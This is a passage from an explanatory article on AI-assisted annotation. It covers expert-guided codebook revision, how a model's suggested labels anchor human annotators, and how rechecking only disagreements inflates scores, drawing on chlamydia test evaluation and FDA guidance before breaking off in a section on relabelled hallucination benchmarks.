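He and colleagues worked with transcripts of mathematics tutoring from three online services for pupils aged about 9 to 18. Their codebook has 29 labels for what a tutor is doing, such as *Giving Hint*, *Prompting Correction* and *Encouraging*, plus "None" for remarks that fit no label. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences wrote a first version of the codebook by January 2026. They then coded new remarks separately for six months, meeting weekly to settle their differences and revise the rules, and finished in July.

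The experiment went back to the January version. Six models from six companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had not coded. For each remark, the team calculated the normalised vote entropy described earlier, a measure that comes from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan:

D = −(Σ p log₂ p) / log₂ n

As before, p is the share of models that chose a label and n is the number of models. Suppose three models answer *Giving Hint*, two *Prompting Correction* and one *Encouraging*. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which contribute 0.500, 0.528 and 0.431. Dividing their sum, 1.459, by log₂ 6, or 2.585, gives 0.56.

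The original measure divides by the logarithm of the number of models or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. With 30 labels and six models, it gives the same score as the formula above. But on a yes-or-no question, a three-to-three split scores 1 by the original formula and 0.39 by the one above. A team that copies a cut-off from another project should therefore check which divisor that project used before applying it.

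Averaging the scores by label shows which parts of the codebook cause trouble. *Revoicing* had the highest average, 0.64, and *Restating* was also in the top four, which suggests that the January codebook did not clearly separate the two. *Feedback Correct*, for telling a student that an answer is right, had the lowest average, 0.19.

### Editing rules, answering questions, giving reasons

The experts then helped revise the codebook in three ways, always with GPT-5.6 Sol doing the drafting. Each time, they worked on 12 of the labels, chosen from the most disputed, the least disputed and the middle of the range.

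To edit the codebook, the model read the disputed remarks and the six models' reasons, then proposed new entries. The experts accepted, rejected or rewrote each change.

The model looked for recurring confusions and wrote six questions per label about them, such as what must be present for the label to apply and when a neighbouring label applies instead. The experts wrote answers without seeing any transcripts, and the model used those answers to revise the entries.

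Each expert read 60 disputed remarks in context, chose a label for each without seeing the models' labels, and wrote down why. The team had picked the remarks for variety as well as disagreement, each time adding the remark with the most competing labels not yet covered. The model then rewrote the entries for the 24 labels the experts had used, taking new rules only from the experts' reasons.

To compare the results, the six models labelled 4,032 other remarks with each codebook. The team combined the models' votes in eight ways and averaged the accuracy against the labels the two experts had agreed on. Weighted F1, in the last column, accounts for both missed labels and wrongly applied ones.

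| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | Weighted F1 on the ten most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version | | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Model's rewrite, no expert | none | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Model's rewrite, edited by experts (better of two settings) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Answers to questions (best of four settings) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Labels with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.568 |
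| July version, written by the experts | see below | 57.8% | 0.429 |

Editing brought almost no gain. When drafting its proposals, the model had to guess on which side of a boundary the experts would place a case, and an expert reading a plausible paragraph may not notice a wrong guess. Earlier trials also suggest that the models could find the disputes but not settle them. Two automatic methods for improving the codebook without expert labels scored 48.7% and 51.2% on a smaller test where the January version scored 55.0%. When two copies of GPT-4o argued over remarks that had divided the experts, each starting from one expert's label, they reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time.

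The best-scoring question-answering setting revised the 12 chosen entries and other labels that the experts had mentioned in their answers, 25 entries in all. The three settings that revised only the 12 chosen entries scored between 55.2% and 58.0%. The experts rated the question-answering workflow the most tiring, at 7 out of 7 for mental effort against 3.5 for labelling with reasons, but also the best at revealing distinctions they had not considered.

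These hours improved more labels than adjudication could have. Used as rulings on single items, the 120 expert labels would have settled less than 2% of the 6,595 remarks. Used to develop new rules, they brought the models' labels into line with the experts' on about 460 more of the 4,032 test remarks, and the same rules can be used to label any number of new transcripts. Adjudication still has the advantage that each item an expert rules on gets an expert's label, whereas 35% of the models' labels differed from the experts' even with the best codebook. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of the task, since the experts themselves at first disagreed on 336 (41%) of their 825 earliest remarks. A project could reasonably do both, revising the rules first and then sending an expert the disagreements that remain.

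The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed remarks, because He and colleagues never had the experts label and explain a random set. Using 120 ordinary remarks with careful reasons might have worked nearly as well. Choosing disputed remarks also missed errors that the models shared. On the ten labels with the least disagreement, the January codebook's F1 was only 0.66, which suggests that the models often agreed with one another but not with the experts.

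### The same two experts

The two experts who gave the reasons had also made the 4,032 reference labels. They finished the July codebook before the three workflows began, and one of them said in a survey afterwards that they had helped write the original. The team kept the test remarks and their labels away from the model that rewrote the codebook, so no answers leaked directly, but the experts had read and discussed all of those remarks.

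The comparison of three hours with six months is therefore misleading. Each expert estimated having spent about 300 hours on the whole project, which also produced 4,857 agreed labels, and He and colleagues say the two times are not directly comparable. The experts brought what they had learned in those 300 hours to the three-hour task, where they could state a distinction in a sentence because they had already argued it out. Two experts shown the same 60 remarks each in January might have given vaguer or conflicting reasons. The result is good evidence that experts who know a codebook well can quickly explain it to models, but much weaker evidence that a new project can skip the six months.

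It also limits what "accuracy" means here. A codebook written from two experts' reasons should bring the models closer to those experts' habits, whether or not other specialists share them. This alone does not explain why labels with reasons beat the July codebook, since the same two experts also wrote the July codebook. One possible explanation is that they wrote it for human readers, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other for models and filled it with quoted borderline cases. Another is that the experts never revised a label once they had agreed on it. Some reference labels therefore follow rules that the July codebook had replaced, and a model that applied the July rules faithfully would be scored as wrong on them.

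The order of the work may also have helped. Both experts did the editing first, the questions second and the labelling with reasons last, with a week or two between each, so they had the most practice by the last task. One of them wrote that their understanding of the codes grew and the quality of their responses changed as they worked. With only two experts, the team could not vary the order enough to measure its effect.

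In a fairer test, specialists who had taken no part in the project would label a few hundred of the test remarks from scratch, and the team would also score every codebook against those labels. If labels with reasons kept their seven-point lead over the July version, the experts' familiarity with the reference labels could not be the cause.

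## Showing annotators the model's label before they decide

In a study by He and colleagues, experts gained almost nothing by editing codebook entries that a model had drafted, probably because wrong guesses are hard to spot in a plausible draft. The same can happen with single labels in human-in-the-loop labelling, when the annotator sees the model's label first and then accepts or changes it. Some projects have people review every item this way, and others only the items on which the model is least confident.

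*Double Triangle Annotation* cites cost reductions of 50% to 96% from reviewing only the doubtful items. Wang and colleagues refined this method in a 2024 study, which Megagon Labs has summarised. One model labelled each item and explained its choice. A second model, trained as a verifier, scored each label using features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabelled the items with the lowest scores. The verifier's scores identified wrong labels better than the first model's own probabilities did.

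### One label reviewed or two labels compared

Reviewing a suggestion makes disagreement a weaker sign of error, because the second label depends on the first.

In the earlier example with independent errors, adjudication left 190 wrong labels among 10,000 items. Suppose instead that the person sees the model's labels first, accepts 400 of the 1,000 wrong ones, and changes 180 of the 9,000 right ones to wrong ones. The dataset then has 580 wrong labels, and 439 remain even if an expert checks all 780 changes and is right on 95% of them. The person and the model differ on 8% of the items instead of 18%, so the coding looks more reliable even though more of the final labels are wrong.

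### Two sets of conversations, seven groups of annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions change annotators' labels when several readings are defensible. They used recorded small-group conversations. In New York in 2022, residents talked about the help they had found during the pandemic and how they had decided about vaccination. In Boston in 2021, people from marginalised communities discussed local problems before a mayoral election. The New York codebook has 20 labels under seven themes (the label *Mistrust or Skepticism*, for example, falls under vaccine hesitancy), and the Boston codebook has 41 under nine.

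The team drew 200 quotes from each collection, and in each of seven groups five crowd workers labelled every quote. Five groups worked on New York:

- one saw no suggestions;
- one saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text under the quote;
- one saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI;
- one found GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form;
- one saw labels from Llama 3.1 70B as text.

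For Boston, one group saw no suggestions and one saw GPT-4's as text. In all, 410 people made about 7,000 annotations.

Workers took longer when they saw suggestions. On the New York quotes, they took 54 seconds per quote without help, 66 with highlighted labels, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's labels as text, and 91 with Llama's. In Boston, the average rose from 72 seconds to 84 with suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time.

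The New York workers who saw the model's suggestions gave higher ratings to their own confidence, their understanding of the task and their grasp of the community's concerns than workers who didn't. But they did no better on simple comprehension checks.

The labels themselves changed a great deal. The table shows the share of the model's suggested labels that the workers also applied, by how many of the five had to agree.

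| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | GPT-4's suggestions in view | Llama's suggestions in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting GPT-4's labels, so telling workers that the labels came from AI did little to reduce the labels' influence on them.

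Majority voting can magnify an influence that all the workers share, even though teams use it to smooth out individual quirks. If each of five workers has a 40% chance of applying a certain label unprompted, a majority will apply it 32% of the time. If the model's suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70%, a majority will apply it 84% of the time.

Such shifts can change a study's findings. Without suggestions, *Basing decisions on data* was the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions, with four quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions as text, it had 19 quotes and tied for second.

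The models' scores rose too. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the unassisted majority labels, but each model scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its own suggestions. A team that built its reference labels this way would conclude that its model was nearly ready to work alone.

Part of that rise may be real improvement. Unassisted workers agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, and someone choosing from 20 possible labels can easily miss one that a suggestion would remind them of. No expert labelled the quotes, so the experiment measured how much the labels changed but not whether they improved.

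### Parsers that scored best on their own corrected output

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), an older experiment, tested annotation quality in parsing, which means marking which word each word in a sentence depends on and how the two are related. In "dogs chase cats", "cats" depends on "chase" as its object. Many projects had built reference data by having people correct a parser's output.

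Five MIT students with months of training worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser. The students did not know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's. The corrections produced three sets of reference labels, and the table shows the percentage of words on which each parser matched each set.

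| Reference made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human-based reference, but each beat the other by three to five points on the reference made from its own output. Each also scored two or three points higher on the reference made from the other parser's output than on the human-based one, because the parsers tended to make some of the same choices and the reviewers left them unchanged.

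The fifth student then ranked the versions that differed, which were shown in random order without their sources. When the versions disagreed about which word a given word depends on, this judge preferred the human-based version to the Turbo-based one in 64% of cases. The preference rose to 79% where the reviewer had approved an answer that only Turbo gave, and fell to 58% where both parsers had given the approved answer. Most of the damage therefore came from answers that comparing the two parsers' outputs would have flagged.

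### How a suggestion pulls a decision

One of Schroeder and colleagues' sample screens shows how anchoring can work. A New York speaker praises a local organisation that runs activities for children and helps people get jobs, and the suggested tag is *Employers*. The codebook reserves that label for an employer's influence on someone's health decisions, which the quote never mentions. The suggestion changes the annotator's question from which of 20 labels apply to whether *Employers* fits, and the word "jobs" makes it seem to fit. The annotator may then never consider the label for resources that helped during the pandemic, whose definition includes employment. Accepting the tag also takes less thought than finding a replacement.

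*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) explains the pull of a model's label with a framework from survey research, where a second coder checks a first coder's work. In this framework, people save effort, rely on shortcuts, respond to how they feel about the source, and assume a suggestion has some logic behind it. To test parts of the framework, the researchers had 2,784 people check emissions figures from tables in company reports. Each figure was presented as an AI's answer, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

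Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Participants who had earlier expressed doubts about AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The kind of error mattered most. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules in the instructions. Codebook errors are mostly of this last kind, which reviewers are most likely to miss.

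Adjudicators have a further reason for care, because the model is least reliable on disputed items. In the worked example with independent errors, the model is right on 90% of all items but on only half of the 1,800 disputed ones. An expert who has learned to trust the model on ordinary items will trust it too much on these.

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong suggestions, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. According to the review, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were always right so that readers would come to trust them. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection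 of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false AI marks had a strong influence on inexperienced readers but not on very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 readings with the marks and 30 without.

In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists extracted cancer data from reports by editing a model's draft, and also coded 196 of the cases without it. Their agreement hardly changed without the draft, but it should have fallen if the draft had been pulling both towards the same answers. Much of what they extracted, such as the organ, is stated in the report, so a suggestion is less likely to sway anyone.

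### Experiments in which suggestions helped

Other studies did find time savings. Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *AnnoABSA*, had experts mark what reviewers of restaurants and other services commented on and whether the comment was favourable. Model suggestions cut the experts' time by 30.5%. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 short texts. They took about 50% longer and agreed slightly less when they labelled without the model. A draft probably saves the most time when annotators have to select phrases and fill in fields, as in the review task. Schroeder and colleagues' workers only had to tick boxes, so most of their time must have gone into reading and thinking.

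Accuracy can also improve. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who judged whether one sentence followed from another did best when they saw both the model's label and its explanation. On a second task, identifying the stance of a text, neither made a significant difference. Wrong labels lowered people's accuracy, and adding the explanation did not change this effect.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17 points on questions the model got right and 5 points, which was within chance, on those it got wrong. People gained mostly by adopting correct answers and seldom by catching mistakes. They tended to settle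 on the first answer and discount the second, even when it was right.

The most useful experiment for designing an adjudicator's screen is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Crowd workers checked whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. The experiment compared ten groups of workers on those 280 sentences. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output.

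Showing workers search results and quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, worked best. Where the checker was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% for unaided workers, a difference within chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the checker was right, but made people significantly worse than unaided workers where it was wrong. Showing another group two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed them.

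When people with the quotations labeled the 280 sentences and the checker labeled the rest, the combined labels were 91.3% accurate, against 89.3% when people had no help. Practice may explain some of the two-point gain, because the unaided labels came from an earlier round. By a later round, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the quotations gave no significant benefit, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. An experienced adjudicator may likewise gain less from the quotations than a new crowd worker.

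### What to put in front of the adjudicator

An expert who can't see the earlier answers and evidence may miss something that the model found. The right label may depend on one sentence in a long medical record, or it may be one of 72 codes that the expert did not think of. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements after seeing both annotators' answers side by side, with the evidence each had selected, and could also give a third answer. If only one annotator had answered, the haematologist checked that answer instead of accepting it by default.

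Showing one side's reasons is riskier. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician first judged alone whether patients matched clinical trials. When the clinician's verdict differed from a model panel's, the clinician reviewed the case again with all five models' reasoning and further arguments for the panel's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this was not blind relabelling, and cites one case in which the clinician kept the original verdict as evidence that the reasoning did not force agreement. One case is weak evidence, and a fairer test would also have shown the clinician arguments for their own verdict.

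The main remedy is to have the expert record a label before seeing the model's. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, a study at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators judged what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as that they are a grandparent. One person per language labelled first. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and selected cases where a model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The researchers found that models helped to identify overlooked cases but relied too much on surface cues. In *SciPaths* (2026), annotators listed the earlier work that a scientific discovery had needed, then used a model to check for omissions.

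Having annotators label before they see the model's label gives up much of the time that suggestions might save, but it lets the project see how often people change their minds and in which direction. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI's verdicts matched the public database's labels on 70% of the images. The students changed 243 of 2,550 decisions. At the end they still differed from the AI on about a third of the images, so they switched to its verdict in at most 22% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it.

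The changes corrected 184 mistakes and introduced 59, according to the database's labels. Most of the students' gain came from 23 images that a panel of one radiologist and two trainees later judged too ambiguous to call, which accounted for 116 of the 184 corrections. On the other 27 images, 61 changes helped and 40 harmed when scored by the panel's labels. The AI had learned from labels in the same database, so on the ambiguous images it was teaching the students to label as the database did. The panel's members often disagreed, so their labels are not clearly the better standard, but the AI's apparent benefit depended heavily on which labels counted as correct.

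Hiding a label's source is a weaker remedy on its own. It prevents the kind of bias that the French breast-screening experiment tested for, but it does not stop anchoring when only one label is on the screen, as the reviewers in Berzak and colleagues' study showed. It works better with two labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of unhelpful patterns of thinking, experts saw the model's label and the original label in random order and could choose either, both, neither or part of one.

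Randomising the order of the labels prevents a preference for the first one from always favouring the same coder. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also records the order for each pair, so that the team can check for such a preference afterwards. Over 400 items, an adjudicator with no preference for either position would choose the first label between 45% and 55% of the time in 19 cases out of 20. A share well outside that range would suggest that position influenced the choices.

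## Medical tests: the bias from rechecking only the disagreements

Hiding the model's label stops it from swaying the expert, but the expert still sees only the items on which the first coders disagreed. If the team scores the model against the finished labels, the score will usually be too high, even if the expert never makes a mistake. Laboratories had this problem in the 1990s with new DNA tests for chlamydia, and the argument over it produced a clear explanation of the bias and a way to avoid it.

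### Scoring a test that may beat its reference

Chlamydia is a common sexually transmitted infection, and clinics screen for it because most people who have it don't notice. The established test was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a swab. Culture rarely finds chlamydia that isn't there, but it misses many infections, partly because bacteria that die on the way to the laboratory won't grow. The new tests copied a stretch of the bacteria's genetic material until there was enough to detect, so they also worked on dead bacteria.

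As in breast screening, the measures are sensitivity (here the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative). Calculating either requires knowing who is infected. Evaluators usually determined this by culture, so whenever a new test detected an infection that culture had missed, the result counted as a false positive.

According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) guidelines, *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (Johnson, Newhall and colleagues, 2002), most evaluators tried to solve this with discrepant analysis. They ran culture and the new test on every sample, then ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed. Where the third test contradicted culture, they replaced culture's result. They assumed that all the other results were right and calculated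 sensitivity and specificity from the corrected data.

In annotation terms, the new test is the model, the old test is the human coder, and the retest is the expert. The laboratories wanted to score the new test, whereas a hybrid pipeline mainly produces labels. A procedure that improves the labels can still distort the score.

In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) pointed out that the method makes a new test look better than it is, even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. W. C. Miller criticised it in a 1998 paper subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right". If the new test and the comparison test are both wrong about a patient, nobody retests the sample, and the new test's result counts as correct. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1999) called the method unscientific as well as biased, because a test under evaluation should have no part in deciding who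 has the disease.

### Tossing a coin instead of retesting

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that the new test's apparent agreement with the reference would improve even if a coin toss replaced the retest. A coin toss carries no information about who is infected, so the whole gain would come from rechecking only the disagreements.

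An invented example in the guidance, with 220 patients, makes the steps easy to follow:

| | Old test positive | Old test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 |
| New test negative | 4 | 171 |

The new test has a sensitivity of 40/44, or 90.9%, and a specificity of 171/176, or 97.2%, when the old test is taken as correct. If coin flips settle the nine disputed samples, they will on average match the new test's result for 2.5 of the five it found positive and two of the four it found negative. Its sensitivity then rises to 42.5/44.5, or 95.5%, and its specificity to 173/175.5, or 98.6%.

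These scores cannot fall, whatever method settles the disputes. If the retest agrees with the old test, the sample still counts as a failure of the new test. If it agrees with the new test, the failure becomes a success. Retesting a sample on which the two tests agreed could turn a success into a failure, but nobody retests those samples.

This bias also inflates a model's score. In the earlier example of 10,000 yes/no items, the model was right on 90%, and an expert who was right 95% of the time settled its disagreements with a person. Against the finished labels, the model would score 91% if the two coders' errors were independent, 95% if they shared 500 errors, and 100% if all their errors were the same. The model's score rises as the pipeline leaves more wrong labels in the data. AI benchmarks can have the same bias if models helped correct their labels.

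### Retesting some of the agreed samples

At an FDA meeting in February 1998, the agency's statistician Kristen Meier suggested also retesting a random sample of the cases on which the two tests agreed. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the statistics. (Garrett and Stephenson worked for Becton Dickinson, which made one of the DNA tests.) They illustrate the method with 3,000 invented samples, taking 200 at random from each of the four groups and giving them a perfect test:

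| New test | Old test | Samples | Truly positive among the 200 retested | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

Against the old test, the new test's sensitivity is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%.

Discrepant analysis would retest only the two groups on which the tests disagree. Of the 600 samples that only the new test called positive, 240 are truly positive. Adding these to the 1,800 that both tests called positive gives 2,040 apparent successes. Of the 200 that only the old test called positive, 30 are truly positive, and these are the new test's only apparent misses. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 2,040/2,070, or 98.6%.

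The full design uses all four groups. The new test was positive for an estimated 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 of the truly positive cases and negative for the other 30 + 60 = 90. Its sensitivity is therefore 1,950/2,040, or 95.6%.

The last two figures differ because of two kinds of shared error. Both tests called 90 healthy samples positive, and discrepant analysis counts these as infections that the new test found. Both tests also missed 60 infections, which discrepant analysis leaves out altogether. If c stands for the shared false alarms and b for the shared misses, then

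sensitivity after discrepant analysis = (true positives + c) / (all infected + c − b) = (1,950 + 90) / (2,040 + 90 − 60)

Both c and b raise the figure, and nothing in the formula can lower it. The effect is easier to see in the share of infections the new test misses, which appears to be 1.4% under discrepant analysis but is actually 4.4%.

Specificity can be worked out from the same table, although Hawkins and colleagues give only the sensitivities:

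| How the disputes were settled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Old test taken as the truth | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Coin toss on the 800 disagreements | 95.5% | 62.5% |
| Perfect test on the 800 disagreements | 98.6% | 61.3% |
| Perfect test on a sample of all four groups | 95.6% | 53.1% |

The coin gives a sensitivity estimate closer to the true value than the perfect test does, but only by luck, since a coin toss is unrelated to who is infected. A plausible estimate is therefore weak evidence that the method behind it is sound.

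The full design needs 800 perfect tests, 200 for each group. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that a plain random sample would need about 1,450 to estimate sensitivity as precisely. They probably understate the difference, because they rounded some intermediate figures too early. Without that rounding, the standard error of their estimate is about 0.57 percentage points instead of 0.7, and a plain random sample would need about 1,900 perfect tests to match it. The design needs so many fewer because the two cheap tests have already sorted the samples into groups, and a few retests are enough to describe each group. However, both cheap tests must first be run on all 3,000 samples.

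The saving is smaller when shared errors are rare within a large group. In the FDA's example, the 171 patients whom both tests called negative include six who are infected. Suppose a laboratory retests all the other samples and a random third of these 171. It has about an 8% chance of finding none of the six, and it would then estimate the new test's sensitivity at 98% when the true figure is 86%. The FDA warned in its draft of the guidance (2003) that so many retests may be needed that it would be simpler to give everyone the perfect test.

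Other statisticians tried to correct the bias without any retests, using models that infer each test's error rates from the pattern of results. Dawid–Skene, which did no better than majority vote on the disputed accounting labels, is one such method. Hawkins and colleagues consider it highly questionable to assume that the tests make independent errors, as most of these models do. The FDA adds that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different answers.

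### Where the method works

Green, Black and Johnson (1998) defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates Computed by Discrepant Analysis*, finding that its bias was small under some conditions. A chlamydia example shows what those conditions might be.

Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 patients are infected. Culture finds 800 of them and never gives a false alarm. The new test finds 90% of the infections that culture finds and 90% of those it misses. It gives a false alarm for 1% of the 19,000 healthy patients, so its true specificity is 99%.

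Judged against culture, the new test finds 720 of 800 infections, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. But its specificity appears to be only 98.1%, because 180 real infections that culture missed count as false alarms. A perfect retest of the disagreements brings specificity back to 99.0%, which is almost exactly right. It also raises sensitivity to 91.8%, because the 20 infections that both tests missed are left out of the calculation. In this example, the laboratory would do best to use discrepant analysis for specificity and the plain comparison with culture for sensitivity.

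The result depends on the two tests making independent errors, and there was reason to doubt this. Most evaluations in women used only a cervical swab, as Johnson and colleagues note, although chlamydia can also infect the urethra. If the bacteria aren't on the swab, neither test will find them. Suppose this raises the number of infections that both tests miss from 20 to 80, while each test's total number of misses stays the same. The new test's sensitivity is still 90%, but it appears to be 97.5% against culture and 97.8% after discrepant analysis. Retesting the disputed swabs would not reveal the infections that both tests missed.

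An imperfect old test generally biases the new test's score. Errors that only the old test makes usually lower the score, while errors that both tests make raise it. Retesting the disagreements removes the first bias but leaves the second. The corrected score is closer to the truth than the raw score if retesting raised it by more than twice the remaining bias. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, retesting raised sensitivity by 8.6 points and left it 3 points too high, so the corrected score was closer. In the FDA's example, retesting raised sensitivity from 90.9% to 97.8%, but the true figure was 86.3%, so the raw score was closer. A laboratory that retests only disagreements can measure the rise but not the remaining bias, so it can't tell which score is closer to the truth.

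Hadgu (1999) disputed the claim that discrepant analysis barely affects specificity, arguing that the overestimates can matter to patients. A small error in specificity matters a great deal when few people have the disease. If 5% of a clinic's patients are infected and a test has 85% sensitivity, about 90% of its positive results are real infections at 99.5% specificity, but only 69% are at 98%. A false positive can lead to unnecessary treatment and a false accusation of infidelity.

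Measured specificity also varied with the choice of retest. Johnson and colleagues report that studies which retested with another amplification test, aimed at a different stretch of genetic material, often found specificity above 99%. Studies that used a microscope-based retest, or compared the new test with culture alone, found 94.1% to 99.5%. Amplification may be better at confirming real infections, or two tests of the same type may sometimes make the same mistake, and Johnson and colleagues list contamination as a particular weakness of amplification tests. Similarly, when a language model adjudicates between a person and another language model, it may side with the model because the model is right or because both make the same mistake.

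Black and Johnson later helped write the CDC's 2002 guidelines, which described the statisticians' objections and summarized test performance from evaluations that had not used discrepant analysis. The new tests still performed well. One of them had a sensitivity of 85.5% on cervical swabs, compared with 74.7% for culture, when a different amplification test was the reference for every patient.

### What the FDA advised

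The FDA sought advice on the problem at its 1998 meeting, published the draft guidance in 2003 and the final version in 2007. Both describe discrepant analysis as "just a more complicated wrong solution". The guidance is not binding, but it tells manufacturers what the agency expects to see:

- If the reference is not the best available method for establishing who has the condition, report how often the two tests agree on positives and on negatives, and don't call these figures sensitivity and specificity.
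- Publish the original table of results. If you retest the disagreements, report the retests separately and don't use them to revise the table.
- To estimate sensitivity and specificity, use the best available method on at least some of the samples where the tests agree, and adjust for how you chose them.
- Don't let the new test's result decide which patients get a further test that helps to define the reference.

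The guidance allows retests of disagreements alone to be used only to find out which test is right more often. In the 220-patient example, the new test is right on eight of the nine disputed samples and the old test on one. These results also show how much better the new test's overall accuracy is in the patients studied, although the FDA says they cannot show how much better the test is. On every agreed sample the tests are either both right or both wrong, so the new test must be right on exactly seven more patients, or 3.2% of the total. The retests don't show how accurate either test is, or how the gap would change in a clinic with fewer infected patients. An annotation team can likewise use adjudicated disagreements to decide whether the model or the human coder is more accurate on its material, provided the adjudicator is reliable and favors neither.

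The draft required the retest to be a "perfect standard" with a negligible risk of error, while the final version requires the best available method, as judged by the medical profession. An expert annotator could meet the final version's requirement but is unlikely to meet the draft's. If the expert is sometimes wrong, even a design that samples all four groups measures how often the model agrees with the expert, not how often the model is right.

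Not all later studies have followed the advice. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, on a test for joint infections, retested disagreements and reported the results, but calculated its scores from the original results. *Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* counted 21 disagreements between a new test and the standard methods. Seven samples had too little material left for a retest, so their original results stood. Retests supported the new test in nine of the others, which the study then reclassified as correct.

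An evaluator can also avoid the bias by giving every patient the same independent reference test. Johnson and colleagues describe two gonorrhoea tests whose makers did this, using an already approved amplification test as the reference. In one study the new test had a sensitivity of 90.2%, against 83.7% for culture, and in the other 100%, against 89.3%. But the new tests were also amplification tests, and some tests of this type react to harmless relatives of the gonorrhoea bacterium. If the reference and the new test both reacted to such a relative, the patient would count as infected, and culture's correct negative result would count as a miss.

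## Hallucination benchmarks relabelled with the models' help

The chlamydia laboratories knew that their old test missed infections. AI researchers suspect similar errors in their benchmarks, many of which score today's models against labels that people assigned years ago. Some of these benchmarks test whether a model can spot hallucinations, here meaning statements in a summary that the source article does not support. When a good model disagrees with an old label, the label may well be wrong, so several teams have sent such disagreements to new adjudicators.

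Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked the hallucination labels on two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, read each article and its summary. Each model wrote a short reason, then copied out the first unsupported phrase or wrote "none". The original label stood if both models agreed with it. Two of the paper's authors, both computer scientists, settled all 41 disputes in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval. Both models scored higher against the new labels, which the researchers take as a sign that the models catch errors the original annotators missed.

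### Four routes from the models to the reference

The models that the new labels would score had also helped to make those labels, in four ways:

- They chose the items. A label came up for review only if at least one model disagreed with it.
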